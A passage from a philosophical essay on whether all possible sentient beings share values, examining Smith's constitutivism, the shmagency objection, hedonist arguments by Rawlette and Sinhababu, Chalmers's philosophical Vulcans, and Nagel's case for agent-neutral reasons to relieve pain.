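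Korsgaard thinks that we must value animals as ends. She argues that when we treat what is good for us as worth pursuing, we value ourselves as beings for whom things can be good or bad, and animals are such beings too. This argument might also give the rock-dweller a claim on us, since it can ache. But that would give us a reason to care about the rock-dweller without giving it any value in common with us.

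## Would fully rational agents end up with the same desires?

Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to show that Caligula already accepts something that commits him to respecting other people. Michael Smith has instead argued for thirty years that Caligula would not want to torture people if he were fully rational. Any desires that every possible agent would have if it were fully rational would satisfy a version of the reflective claim that covers agents. Smith has given two quite different arguments that such desires exist, and he now thinks the first one failed.

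### Convergence in *The Moral Problem*

Smith's book *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about three claims that are hard to accept together. The first is that morality is objective. The second is that judging an act to be right is necessarily connected to being moved to do it. The third is Hume's view that people act only when they have a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that desires don't represent facts. So it seems that a moral judgement can't both represent an objective fact and move us by itself.

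Smith's solution was to define what is desirable as what we would desire if our beliefs and desires were immune to what he calls reasoned criticism. A moral judgement could then be a belief about a matter of fact and still be connected to what a rational person wants. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) lists the kinds of criticism he had in mind. We may be ignorant or mistaken about how to get what we want, want a means more strongly than our desire for the end would justify, or fail to want something that we would want if we imagined it vividly. Our intrinsic desires, which are for things we want for their own sake, may also be too specific or may not fit together.

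Gibbard's Caligula could apparently pass all these tests, since even his wish for everyone else to suffer is general. A nurse who wanted everyone to be well could pass them too. If "desirable" meant only "what the speaker would want after passing these tests", torture would be desirable for Caligula but not for the nurse, and neither would be mistaken. Smith thought this relativism was incompatible with the objectivity of morality, so he added that a desire is arbitrary, and still open to criticism, unless everyone who passed the other tests would share it.

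"Everyone" has to include every possible being, because Smith thinks agreement among actual people could be an accident, like the agreement in the cruel world described earlier. So on his definition, a value is desirable if and only if it meets the reflective version of the universal criterion, except that the criterion covers only agents and requires immunity to reasoned criticism instead of ideal reflection.

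The definition does not imply that anything is desirable. Suppose a village defines its champion as the person who can beat everyone else at arm-wrestling. If Ann beats Bob, Bob beats Carol and Carol beats Ann, the definition is clear but the village has no champion. Similarly, if Caligula could pass the tests without changing, reducing anyone's suffering would not be desirable under the definition. If every value had some dissenter like him, nothing would be desirable.

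Smith recognized this and argued separately that ideal reasoners' desires would converge. He thinks rational people want what they judge desirable, so if argument could bring their judgements into agreement, their desires should agree too. He expected that more and more people would reason well about these questions as religious thinking lost influence and critical thinking improved.

Smith now thinks this argument fails because of a problem that Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised in 2010. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Shinger's are utilitarian, while Shcanlon thinks morality consists of principles people can justify to one another. To say whether either of them is an ideal reasoner, we need to know whose premises deserve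 to be believed. We can't identify those premises as the ones that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because that truth was supposed to depend on what ideal reasoners desire.

In the book, Smith tried to disqualify people guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he did not show how to identify such people without already assuming which desires ideal reasoners would share. If we do assume this, we fall into the triviality trap again, since ideal reasoners will agree only because we have refused to call anyone else ideal.

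### From good toasters to good agents

Smith's second argument, which he developed in several papers between 2011 and 2015, does not rely on moral debate to bring people together. Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, starts from an idea of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's, that some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A toaster is a device for browning bread, so one that burns it is a bad toaster. There is no such thing as a bad pebble. Smith thinks that agents are like toasters in this respect, and argues as follows:

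1. An agent is a being that can know the world it lives in and satisfy its desires there.
2. The better and more reliably it can do both, the better it is as an agent. An ideal agent does both fully, and would do so in a wide range of other circumstances.
3. Knowing the world and satisfying one's desires can conflict, unless one has an overriding desire not to interfere with one's own knowledge. So an ideal agent has this desire.
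4. An ideal agent does what it can now to be ideal later. So it also wants to maintain its abilities and not to interfere with its later use of them.
5. Other agents stand in much the same relation to it as its own later self does. So it wants to help them have these abilities, and not to interfere with their use of them.
6. What is desirable for any agent is what its ideal counterpart would desire.
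7. So every agent has a reason to help all agents and not to interfere with them.

In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith illustrates the conflict between knowledge and desire with an agent that wants to believe that grass is red. The agent can't satisfy this desire and also know what colour grass is. Hume lets an ideal agent want anything, so his ideal agent could have this conflict. An agent with a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge would look at the grass and learn its colour.

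A follower of Hume could reply that even an ideal agent sometimes has to choose between keeping some knowledge and satisfying a desire. Smith thinks we should accept this only if nothing could make the agent's mind more unified, and the extra desire does. One could also point out that the grass-counter has no wish to be wrong about grass, so he may never face the conflict. Smith would say that the grass-counter is lucky to have desires that avoid it, but an ideal agent must be able to cope with whatever desires it happens to have.

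Smith makes a similar argument about the future. An agent might want something to be true next year, whether or not it still wants it then, and arrange now to thwart its later self if it changes its mind. Another might not care that it is about to lose the ability to satisfy its desires. Smith thinks both are already less than ideal, because neither does what it can now to be a good agent later.

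The extension to other people matters most for morality. An agent can directly control what it believes and wants now, but not what it will believe and want tomorrow, or what others believe and want. It can only help or hinder its later self and others. Smith concludes that it would be arbitrary for an ideal agent to care about its later self and not about others. In his lecture, he adds that an agent's abilities are more secure if its neighbours are disposed to help it and leave it alone, so ideal agents who live among others must have ideal neighbours.

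If the argument works, Caligula is a bad agent in the same sense that a toaster that burns bread is a bad toaster. An ideal version of him would want to help people and not interfere with them, so he has a reason to do the same, even if he doesn't want to. Smith derives more familiar duties in the same way. If a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema and then doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it, he has interfered with her knowledge by giving her a false belief, and with her desires by leaving her to wait for someone who isn't coming. A father who teaches his daughter that books are useless, and that she can get ahead only by attaching herself to a powerful man, has failed to help her become a good agent.

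These desires concern each agent's own conduct. Davis explains in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) that an ideal agent wants to avoid interfering, which is different from wanting to minimize interference overall. On the raft, neither of two ideal agents would snatch the blanket from the other, but this doesn't settle who should have it. Helping can also conflict with not interfering. Davis would know the world better after learning some econometrics, but has a very strong desire not to spend any summers studying it. Forcing Davis to study would improve one ability by interfering with the use of another. Davis argues that not interfering should usually take priority.

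### Is the argument circular?

Michael Bukoski published a detailed critique of Smith's argument in 2016. Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* sets out Bukoski's main objections (spelling his name "Bukowski") and answers two of them.

Bukoski thinks the argument is circular because Smith has chosen an account of agency that already suits morality. Bukoski asks why a good agent should have to stay good indefinitely, when a good missile destroys itself on reaching its target. Bukoski also asks why an agent should treat other people like its later self, when only the later self is the same person as the agent. If Smith's only answer is that impartiality seems right, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

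Lindeman replies that a missile has to stay in working order only until its job is done, but an agent's job is never done. We can finish eating a peach, but we never finish caring for our friends or being good neighbours, so an agent's abilities have to last.

This fits most people, but the being on its way to the lake has only one desire, and it will have nothing left to do once the water has dissolved it. Lindeman could answer that an agent's job is to satisfy whatever desires it has, and that this job has no natural end even if a particular desire does. Lindeman also allows that an agent may destroy itself, because ceasing to exist doesn't make it a worse agent. So the being may dissolve itself, but apparently it shouldn't do anything that would leave it alive with a weaker mind.

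Lindeman argues that an ideal agent cares about other people because agents depend on one another. If I damage your abilities today, I may need them tomorrow, and I could come to depend on anyone. Even an ideal agent doesn't know the future, so it can be sure of protecting its own abilities only if it wants to help everyone and not to interfere with anyone.

This is the weakest part of the defence. If remote possibilities count, so does the possibility that a stranger I help will later use that help against me. Lindeman raises this problem in a note and leaves it to Smith to explain why it doesn't matter. An emperor with many enemies might think it safer to weaken them than to help them. The argument also makes concern for others look like insurance, whereas Smith's ideal agents are supposed to want to help for its own sake.

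Bukoski also objects that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. In the comparison with toasters, an ideal agent is one that is excellent of its kind, while in Smith's theory of reasons it is a fully rational agent, whose desires determine what the rest of us have reason to do. An excellent burglar is good at stealing without getting caught, but his desires don't give anyone a reason to steal. So even if all excellent agents wanted to help people, it would not follow that we have a reason to help.

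Lindeman replies that a fully rational agent would have every desire an agent needs to be excellent. On Smith's theory, a fully rational agent must be well informed, because an ignorant one could desire the right things only by luck. An agent with no desire to protect its own thinking would also be relying on luck, because some other desire might lead it to undermine its judgement. This explains well why a fully rational agent would not want to deceive itself, but it supports a desire to help strangers only if the argument from dependence succeeds. Lindeman deliberately limits this defence and is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds in the end.

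### What Smith keeps and what he gives up

In 2024 the *Belgrade Philosophical Annual* marked thirty years of *The Moral Problem* with an issue that includes Smith's reassessment of the book and Nathan Howard's "Convergence and the Agent's Point of View". Smith gives up the argument that ideal reasoners would reach the same moral beliefs, and the requirement that they agree on everything desirable. He now accepts that ideal agents can want different things and lead different lives, and that many of their reasons are arbitrary in this way.

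In 1994 Smith was analysing the moral concepts that ordinary people use, and he thought philosophers with rival analyses were wrong about their own concepts. He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he assumed, and he wants to describe concepts available to anyone who understands the basic structure of the world. He also used to think his theory was neutral between utilitarianism and deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, but he now thinks it supports a form of deontology.

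He still thinks that the three claims in his book pose the central problem, that moral facts give agents reasons whatever they want, and that we should define the desirable in terms of desires that are immune to reasoned criticism. He still thinks this requires nothing beyond natural facts. In his view, fully rational agents still necessarily converge, but only on two desires: that everyone be helped, and that one not interfere with anyone.

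The new starting point resembles Descartes's discovery that he could not doubt his own existence. Suppose you wonder whether you can know anything by reflection alone, and you think about it to find out. You discover that you exist. You have also acted, because you thought about the question out of a desire to know and a belief that thinking would help. Smith argues that you therefore know you are an agent in a world of time and causes. He concludes that either we have no thoughts with any content, or we are agents subject to moral requirements.

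At most, this shows that beings who investigate such questions are agents. Tunes sometimes come into our heads without our doing anything. If all of a being's thoughts came to it that way, it might notice that it existed even though it had never acted.

The rest of the argument resembles the earlier one, but Smith now compares his theory of reasons with Hume's. He asks which theory describes ideal agents who would more reliably do what they have most reason to do. On Hume's theory, an ideal agent can have self-control. It might pinch itself whenever it was about to act against its better judgement, so that the pain changed what it most wanted to do. But its later desires might still undo its present plans, and other people might still get in its way. On Smith's theory, anyone who lacks the desires to help and not to interfere is open to criticism. If an ideal agent's neighbour stopped wanting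 to leave it alone, the neighbour could see that this was a fault and use self-control to behave well anyway. Since neither theory requires anything beyond natural facts, Smith thinks this advantage makes his theory better than Hume's.

This is not obviously evidence for a theory of reasons. Life would be easier for each of us if everyone else had a reason to leave us alone, but that doesn't show that they have one. Some other theory might also do better on the same test, since neighbours could hardly frustrate an ideal agent that wanted only to accept whatever happened. Smith could reply that an ideal agent must be able to satisfy its desires whatever they are, but a Humean may not accept that description of an ideal agent. Smith postpones arguing that his conception is the best one.

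In the 2024 paper, Smith counts infants, kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects as agents, because desires and simple beliefs explain what they do. But he thinks they have no normative reasons, which are reasons that justify an action, because they cannot understand that ignoring such a reason would leave them open to criticism. So his claim that all possible agents have the same moral obligations covers only reflective agents, and not sharks, for example, which have no obligation to help anyone and presumably no desire to.

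### Why be an agent?

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that all constitutivist arguments, including Smith's, have the same flaw. Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question* that Enoch is willing to assume constitutivists have described agency correctly. Enoch then imagines a *shmagent*, a being very similar to an agent but without whatever feature is supposed to give agents their reasons. The shmagent is happy as it is and asks why it should be an agent.

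Enoch compares agency to chess. Advancing a rook may be the correct move, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should stop playing and leave. The rules of chess give a player a reason to make a certain move only if the player has a reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the standards of agency likewise give us reasons only if we have a reason to be agents, and that those standards can't supply that reason themselves. Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) summarises the objection as an argument with two premises: constitutivism is true only if we can't escape the features of agency that are supposed to explain our reasons, and we can escape them. The conclusion is that constitutivism is false.

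Luca Ferrero, whose encyclopedia entry on constitutivism came up in the last section, denies that we can escape agency in the relevant sense. According to Leffler, Ferrero argues that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, all our other activities, including chess, are exercises of agency. Second, anyone who deliberates about whether to stop being an agent is already exercising agency, so nobody can ask Enoch's question from outside agency.

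Enoch replies that we can't infer that we should do something from the fact that we can't avoid doing it. Ferrero answers that he never meant inescapability to create norms, only to show that the shmagent can't ask its question. Enoch also thinks it doesn't matter who asks. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2018) describes Enoch's example of a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. She doesn't follow her own advice, but her argument could still be sound.

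Silverstein thinks that agency is easy to escape, since we do it every time we fall asleep. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, for instance when choosing between a local and a general anaesthetic, or whether to jump on a grenade to save his comrades. The standards of agency may favour giving up his agency, and this doesn't undermine them. A shmagent, however, can't act for reasons, so it can't have any reason to become an agent. Similarly, someone who is asleep has no reason to wake up, because nobody wakes up for a reason.

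Paakkunainen thinks that a shmagent could ask Enoch's question, because a being that never acted might still be a good philosopher and wonder whether *agents* have a reason to be agents. But constitutivists don't need such a reason. A ball can be red because of the way its surface reflects light, and we don't need another red thing to explain this. Similarly, the standards of agency could explain why certain facts are reasons without any further reason to be an agent. Paakkunainen accepts that constitutivists still have to explain why agency gives us reasons when chess doesn't, but they had to explain this before Enoch raised his question. One suggestion is that deliberating well is the same as deliberating well as an agent. Deliberating well as a jewel thief is clearly not the same as deliberating well, so constitutivists would have to show that agents are different.

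Smith answered Enoch in 2015 that he had shown reasons could be derived from agency by deriving them. Enoch has since responded to Smith directly. In a manuscript quoted by Lindeman, Enoch asks why we should care about the function of agency, and says we should not be satisfied with the answer "because this is what 'reason' means". Lindeman replies that Smith doesn't have to make anyone care. He only has to show that the function of agency explains why all agents have certain reasons.

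Lindeman is right that people can have reasons they don't care about. But Enoch's question is a good one for Smith, who says it is true by definition that our reasons depend on what excellent agents would want. Caligula could admit that he is a bad agent by Smith's standard and ask why this matters more than being a bad burglar. If Smith replies that this is just what having a reason means, Caligula can agree that he has a "reason" to stop and still ask why reasons of that kind are so important.

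Whether Enoch is right makes little difference to the universal criterion, however. If a shmagent could be conscious, it is a possible sentient being, so the criterion covers it whether or not it has a reason to become an agent. Silverstein thinks that without whatever makes us agents, shmagents would be less like us than like squirrels, which do many things but never act for a reason. This may be a good reply to Enoch, but squirrels are presumably sentient. If they have no reasons to act, the standards of agency don't bind them, and there is no sign that they want to help all agents. Some much cleverer beings may not be agents either. Leffler argues that a sufficiently sophisticated shmagent could have practical reasons without being an agent in the constitutivist's sense.

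Constitutivists can fairly say that their claims were only about agents. A value that every possible reflective agent had reason to adopt would still be remarkable, since it would apply to extraterrestrials as much as to us. But it would leave out the rock-dweller, as Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments do.

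## Is pleasure good and suffering bad for every being that can feel?

The rock-dweller can't reason, choose or help anyone, but it can feel pain. If suffering is bad for every being that feels it, we share a value with the rock-dweller that arguments about agency could not establish. Any value we share with it would then come from what it is like to be sentient.

Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, argues that we learn what "good in itself" and "bad in itself" mean by feeling pleasure and pain. On her view, a cake is good because of the pleasure it gives, while the pleasure is good because of how it feels. She imagines a scientist who lists every quality found in human experience and, after the colours, sounds and smells, comes to two that can be described only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette concludes that anyone who describes these feelings accurately has already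 evaluated them.

On this view, Caligula's pleasure in torture is just as good in itself as someone else's equal pleasure in nursing an injured bird. Rawlette accepts this but adds that a disposition to enjoy other people's suffering is one of the worst a person can have, because of what it does to everyone else.

The philosopher G. E. Moore objected to definitions of this kind. He argued that "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing, because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that the first question seems open only because "good" has several senses, and a pleasure that is good in itself may still have terrible effects. She thinks anyone who called unpleasant feelings good in themselves in every way would have to be talking about other feelings.

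That argument doesn't settle the case of D, the possible being that rates less pain −4. D might say, "It feels awful, and I'm all for it." If we insist that D can't mean what we mean by "awful", we rule out disagreement by definition. Even if Rawlette is right about what "good in itself" means, her claim is about what is good, not about what beings value. To show that every sentient being values pleasure, she would also have to show that no being could feel something good and be indifferent to it.

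### Sinhababu's Universality Argument

Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, also identifies goodness with pleasure, but denies that this is true by definition. He thinks that "Famine is good" is a coherent falsehood, like "Gandhi lived in Finland". He argues as follows:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please all metaphysically possible moral perceivers.
2. Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes that perceiver's pleasure accurate.
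3. Something makes the pleasure of all perceivers accurate if and only if it is pleasure.
4. So something is good if and only if it is pleasure.

A moral perceiver is a being that can be pleased or displeased and takes these feelings to be about objective features of the world. We are moral perceivers, but the rock-dweller probably isn't, since it aches without judging anything. Being pleased includes both hoping for something and being delighted by it. Sinhababu thinks food can be delicious even if it pleases only some of us, but morality has to be universal. If aliens told us that famine is good, we would disagree with them about whether everyone should feel hope or horror at famine.

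Sinhababu grants that no one thing pleases all possible moral perceivers, whose feelings vary enormously. He claims only that one thing should please them all. So he defends a version of the binding claim limited to moral perceivers, and would agree that the corresponding held claim is false.

The premise about accuracy treats moral feelings as a kind of perception. If you look at a triangle and see a trapezoid, you aren't seeing as you should. Sinhababu thinks that, similarly, if a famine delights you, you aren't feeling as you should, because your delight doesn't correspond to what is happening. He can agree with Hume that desires don't represent the world, because his argument is about feelings. He also thinks his argument has an advantage over Kantian ones, since an action doesn't represent anything and so can't be accurate.

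Sinhababu cites experiments as evidence that moral feelings work like perception. People in these experiments judged actions more harshly when the room smelled unpleasant or the questionnaire was annoyingly hard to read. This suggests that feelings influence moral beliefs. But if a bad smell makes me harsher towards a thief, it seems to be interfering with my judgement, not helping me perceive the theft. Many things, such as tiredness and alcohol, influence beliefs without representing what the beliefs are about.

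### Does a hope have to resemble what it is about?

The argument depends most on its third premise, which says that a feeling is accurate when it is like its object. Some representations are accurate in this way. A quotation is accurate if it has the same words as the original, and "vroom" is a better imitation of a car than "oink". Sinhababu's most useful example is empathy. If I feel sad on your behalf but you are happy, my empathy misrepresents you. He argues that because hope is pleasant, it is accurate when it is about something pleasant.

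He thinks standards of accuracy other than likeness would give different beings different answers. Suppose an experience is accurate when it is about whatever normally causes it. If lemons look yellow to us and purple to some aliens, both experiences can be accurate. That seems fine for colours, but if famine normally delighted the aliens, their delight would be accurate too. Likeness gives every possible perceiver the same answer, because pleasure resembles pleasure whoever feels it.

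However, many accurate representations are nothing like what they represent. A loud alarm can accurately signal silent smoke, and my fear of a bear is accurate if the bear is dangerous, even if the bear isn't afraid. Sinhababu accepts that likeness is not the standard for every representation, so he needs a reason to think it is the standard for hope. Likeness is the standard for empathy because to empathise is to try to feel what someone else feels, but someone who hopes for rain is not trying to match a feeling.

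Sinhababu would say that a hope for rain is accurate only to the extent that the rain brings pleasure. On Sinhababu's account, it is a misperception to hope that a lost painting has survived at the bottom of the sea, where nobody will ever enjoy it. A hedonist may accept this, but it's hard to see why anyone else would.

Sinhababu also needs to explain which likeness makes a feeling accurate. A hope can be pleasant, faint and brief, but its object presumably doesn't have to be faint or brief for the hope to be accurate. Similarly, printing the word "grass" in green doesn't make it more accurate. Sinhababu can reply that pleasantness is what makes a hope a positive feeling. This is plausible, but a positive feeling might be accurate because its object deserves it, whether or not the object is pleasant, which is roughly what his opponents think.

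Other standards besides likeness would also be the same for everyone. In a photographic negative, dark areas represent light ones, and this rule is the same for every viewer. If pleasure worked like a negative, it would be accurate when it was about displeasure. All possible perceivers should then be pleased by suffering, and Caligula, who enjoyed the suffering of others, would be an excellent judge of moral reality.

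This is a silly theory, and Sinhababu could reject it because likeness is simpler and because we know of feelings, such as empathy, that seem to represent by likeness. But simplicity doesn't clearly favour his own version. He allows that it might be simpler still to say that each pleasure is accurate only about itself. He rejects this because it would lead to egoism, with no object that all perceivers should be pleased by. So he uses simplicity to choose among universal standards, having assumed that one exists. An error theorist, who thinks all moral claims are false because nothing makes them true, would deny this assumption, and Sinhababu himself considers error theory coherent.

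If the argument succeeded, its conclusion would be substantive and impartial. Sinhababu thinks all of us should hope for pleasure regardless of who feels it or when, and should even hope that future botanists will fill lifeless planets with plants that feel pleasure. But Caligula could accept the whole argument without changing his values. He could admit that his delight doesn't resemble his victims' agony and still feel it. This fits Sinhababu's view that moral beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire.

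### Pain that people choose and pain that people don't mind

If possible beings don't all favour pleasure in general, perhaps each of them at least opposes its own suffering. An obvious objection is that people often choose pain. They run marathons, eat painfully hot chillies and whip themselves as a penance.

In "The Limits of Objectivity", a lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the philosopher Thomas Nagel observes that people who pursue pain usually have some further reason, such as guilt or sexual masochism, whereas people who avoid it need no further reason. A penitent who whips himself has to mind the pain, because otherwise it would not be a penance. Some masochists may enjoy the sensation itself, in which case they are not suffering from it. A being can therefore want something more than it wants relief, but neither example shows that it can suffer without minding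 at all.

D is a harder case because we can suppose it wants its own agony for no further reason. Whether this is possible depends on what makes pain bad for the one who feels it.

People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows damage to the brain's insula, say that a pinprick hurts but do not seem to mind. They may smile, and may not pull their hand away. Rawlette describes similar effects in people who have taken morphine or had a lobotomy. They still feel the sensation, but it no longer feels bad. So if "pain" means only the sensation, some actual people don't mind pain. A defender of the candidate has to say that every being minds suffering, which includes whatever these patients have lost.

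Philosophers disagree about what makes a sensation a pain. Street and Korsgaard think it is the creature's attitude toward the sensation. For Street, a pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to do whatever would stop it. Korsgaard points out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser can help with pain even though the sensations stay the same.

Rawlette thinks the patients have lost a further feeling of badness, which is more than a tendency to avoid the sensation. A reflex can pull a hand away without conscious pain, and newborn babies seem to feel pain although they can't plan to avoid it. She also describes the work of Paul Brand, who treated people who couldn't feel pain in their hands and feet because of leprosy. Brand gave them gloves and socks with sensors that warned them when they were about to injure themselves, but the warnings didn't stop them. He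 then tried a system that caused pain where they still had feeling, and they switched it off. Rawlette concludes that an effective warning must be both felt and motivating in itself.

Neither account gives much support to the claim that all sentient beings value avoiding suffering. If suffering is defined as whatever sensation a being wants to stop, the claim is trivial. If suffering is a feeling distinct from the wish to stop it, some possible being might have the feeling without the wish. Lewis imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, but who has no inclination to get rid of it. Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, remarks that the madman's pain is surely still bad for him. If so, suffering can be bad for a being that does not value avoiding it.

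A defender could take a middle position. Perhaps anyone who has the feeling must want it to stop, at least a little, because of what the feeling is like and not because of how we define "suffering". Nagel suggests something close to this. He says that pain simply evokes the desire to be rid of it, and that we want it to stop because it is bad, not the other way round. This would rule out both D and the madman without making the claim true merely by definition. It is quite plausible as a description of us, but the evidence from Brand's patients can't show whether it is true of every possible mind, and it isn't clear what evidence could. The value would also be self-directed, like the wish for comfort on the raft.

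### Philosophical Vulcans

Some possible beings can't suffer at all. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers discusses *philosophical Vulcans*, which consciously perceive, think and act but feel no pleasure, pain, happiness or sadness. He named them after the Vulcans of *Star Trek*, although those Vulcans do have feelings and have learned to control them. As far as Chalmers knows, no human is a philosophical Vulcan. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is about halfway to being one. She feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

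The colour-watcher was a very simple being of this kind. A Vulcan is harder to dismiss, because it can be as intelligent as we are and have projects of its own, such as advancing science or helping its neighbours.

If "sentient" means "conscious", the candidate fails, because a Vulcan, who is conscious but never suffers, might care only about astronomy. Other Vulcans might want less suffering for others because they judge it important, but the candidate requires every being to hold the value, so one exception is enough to refute it. It is true that no Vulcan suffers without minding it, but only because Vulcans never suffer, just as it is true that all of a childless man's children are musicians. This doesn't show that every Vulcan holds the value.

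Chalmers defends the possibility of Vulcans against the objection that every conscious state feels at least slightly good or bad. He replies that many everyday perceptions and thoughts seem neutral. He also argues that motivation doesn't require pleasure, since neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and think each can occur without the other. Evidence about actual brains can't settle what is possible for all minds, but a defender of the candidate value has to show that the description of a Vulcan is contradictory, and it doesn't seem to be.

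The defender can instead use "sentient" in its narrower sense, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) do in *Artificial Persons*. But if the only reason for excluding Vulcans is that they don't fit the conclusion, the candidate will be true by definition. Recent work on moral status might provide a better reason. That work is about which beings matter morally for their own sake, not what they value, but if nothing could matter to a Vulcan, there would be some justification for leaving Vulcans out of a claim about shared values.

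Chalmers thinks that Vulcans matter about as much as we do. He says it would be wrong to kill five of them to save one human, and monstrous to kill one to avoid an hour's drive. He also considers people whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it would be strange if losing those faint feelings meant they no longer mattered. If they matter much less, then so do actual people with muted emotions, which Chalmers also finds monstrous.

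Smithies distrusts these intuitions. It would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest to save an hour's drive, but nothing is good or bad for a rainforest from its own point of view. He imagines a Blob that drifts along the ocean floor, notices red things and thinks about them, but is completely indifferent to them and to its own survival. He can't see how anything could make the Blob's life go better or worse.

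A Vulcan has goals, which the Blob lacks, but Smithies thinks these goals make no difference. He borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear anything, and neither turning the radios on nor the thought of it gives him any pleasure. Smithies thinks that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on a radio and is not really a desire. In his view, a desire gives us a reason to act only by disposing us to feel pleasure at the thought of what we want. If so, a Vulcan's interest in science gives it no reason to do science either.

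Chalmers answers that the Vulcan does science because it judges science to be important, whereas the man has no such judgement about radios. Smithies thinks such a judgement can only pass on whatever justification it already has, so it can't provide a reason by itself. Chalmers replies that one could say the same about mathematical beliefs, which we don't usually think need support from pleasure. Luke Roelofs takes a middle position, on which a being matters if it has conscious states of a kind that can rationally motivate it, but leaves open whether Vulcans have any.

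This disagreement matters a great deal for how we should treat Vulcans, but neither view saves the candidate in its wide form. If Chalmers is right, Vulcans have values, but these need not include pleasure or the relief of suffering. If Smithies is right, Vulcans have no desires, so they presumably value nothing and are counterexamples to every proposed shared value. Smithies's view does offer a principled reason to exclude Vulcans from the domain, because the exclusion would rest on a general theory of desire.

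But it may be wrong to exclude beings just because nothing in their lives feels good or bad. In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (2025), Van der Deijl imagines Constanze, whose illness leaves her conscious but without pleasure or anything else that makes her life good or bad on balance. We would wrong her if we could easily cure her and didn't. Van der Deijl concludes that conscious beings matter because they have some level of welfare, even if that level is zero. Richard Chappell suggests in *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) that having nothing good or bad in its life might itself be bad for a Vulcan, and that we would have strong reason to give it the ability to feel.

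Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further and argue that an artificial system with no experience could in principle be a person in John Rawls's political sense. Such a person needs a sense of justice and a conception of the good, and they argue that neither requires sentience. The universal criterion would not apply to this system, because it has no experience. But if the system could have a conception of the good without feeling anything, a conscious Vulcan could presumably have one too, and that conception would not have to include pleasure.

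### From my agony to yours

Suppose we leave Vulcans out and consider only beings that can suffer. It is easy to run together three claims about them:

- My suffering is bad as I feel it.
- I have a reason to end it.
- Anyone has a reason to end it.

The rock-dweller's ache may be bad in how it feels. But the rock-dweller can't do anything about the ache, so it is odd to say that the rock-dweller has a reason to end it. A passer-by with a painkiller might have a reason to end it.

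In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that we have reasons to avoid our own suffering. He is arguing against subjectivists, who think that our reasons depend on our desires. As Edward explains, Parfit imagines someone who does not care about future agony. Parfit thinks this person has a reason to avoid it, but subjectivism implies that he doesn't, so Parfit concludes that subjectivism is false. He uses future agony because he thinks that being in agony now already involves intensely disliking what one feels.

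A subjectivist could reply that the person will desperately want the agony to stop once it starts, and that this later desire gives him a reason to avoid it now. That amendment seems sensible, but it gives up the idea that only present desires count. The subjectivist could instead accept that the person has no reason to avoid the agony. Nagel doubts that anyone can sincerely believe this. He suggests looking at someone about to touch a hot stove and trying not to judge that they have a reason to stop.

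Most of us would fail at this, which is some evidence that Parfit and Nagel are right about reasons. But Parfit's argument assumes that a person could be fully informed and still not care about his own future agony. If such a person is possible, then some possible beings can suffer but don't care about avoiding their future suffering, even if every being that can suffer ought to.

Nagel uses the example of a hospital ward full of people rescued from a fire to argue that one person's pain gives everyone a reason to want it relieved. One patient says he understands why he and his groaning neighbour each have a reason to take a painkiller for their own pain. But he asks why the neighbour's pain should give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's own, and its awfulness gives him a reason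 to want it relieved.

Nagel also argues that it would be peculiar if pain mattered only to the person feeling it. I would have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but from an impartial point of view there would be no reason for me to take it. He contrasts pain with personal projects such as running a marathon, which he is content not to care about. Unlike a runner's desire to finish, the desire for a burn to stop hurting is not chosen.

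Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, adds that the thought that a pain is *mine* is not part of how bad it feels. So when I consider the pain impartially, I can keep my original attitude that this experience should not go on, whoever is having it. Rawlette similarly argues that her own pain seems like something anyone who can help should relieve, and that the feeling includes nothing about who should act.

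Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, replies that two pains can be equally awful without giving everyone a reason to stop both. They would give everyone a reason only if the awfulness were bad for everyone and not just for the sufferer, and he thinks Nagel has given no reason to believe it is. The point about "mine" doesn't supply one, because if a pain contains no reference to me, it presumably contains no reference to everybody either. Someone in agony may also feel that anyone nearby ought to help, but this could be a plea that a social animal adds to the pain, and the rock-dweller's ache might hurt just as much without it.

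Rawlette also argues from personal identity. She thinks I am the same person over time only because of connections among experiences, desires and beliefs. If those connections can't make my future pain matter more than yours, and I have a reason to prevent mine, then I have as much reason to prevent yours. But if nothing important connects me to the person who will have my toothache tomorrow, I might instead conclude that I have no special reason to care about that person or you. A being that cared only about its present pain could accept everything Rawlette says about identity without coming to care about any other pain.

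Korsgaard thinks Nagel was wrong to ask whether pain matters only to the sufferer or matters from no particular point of view. She holds that values rest on relations between people. This may explain well what two patients on a ward owe each other, but it helps less with a possible being that has no such relations.

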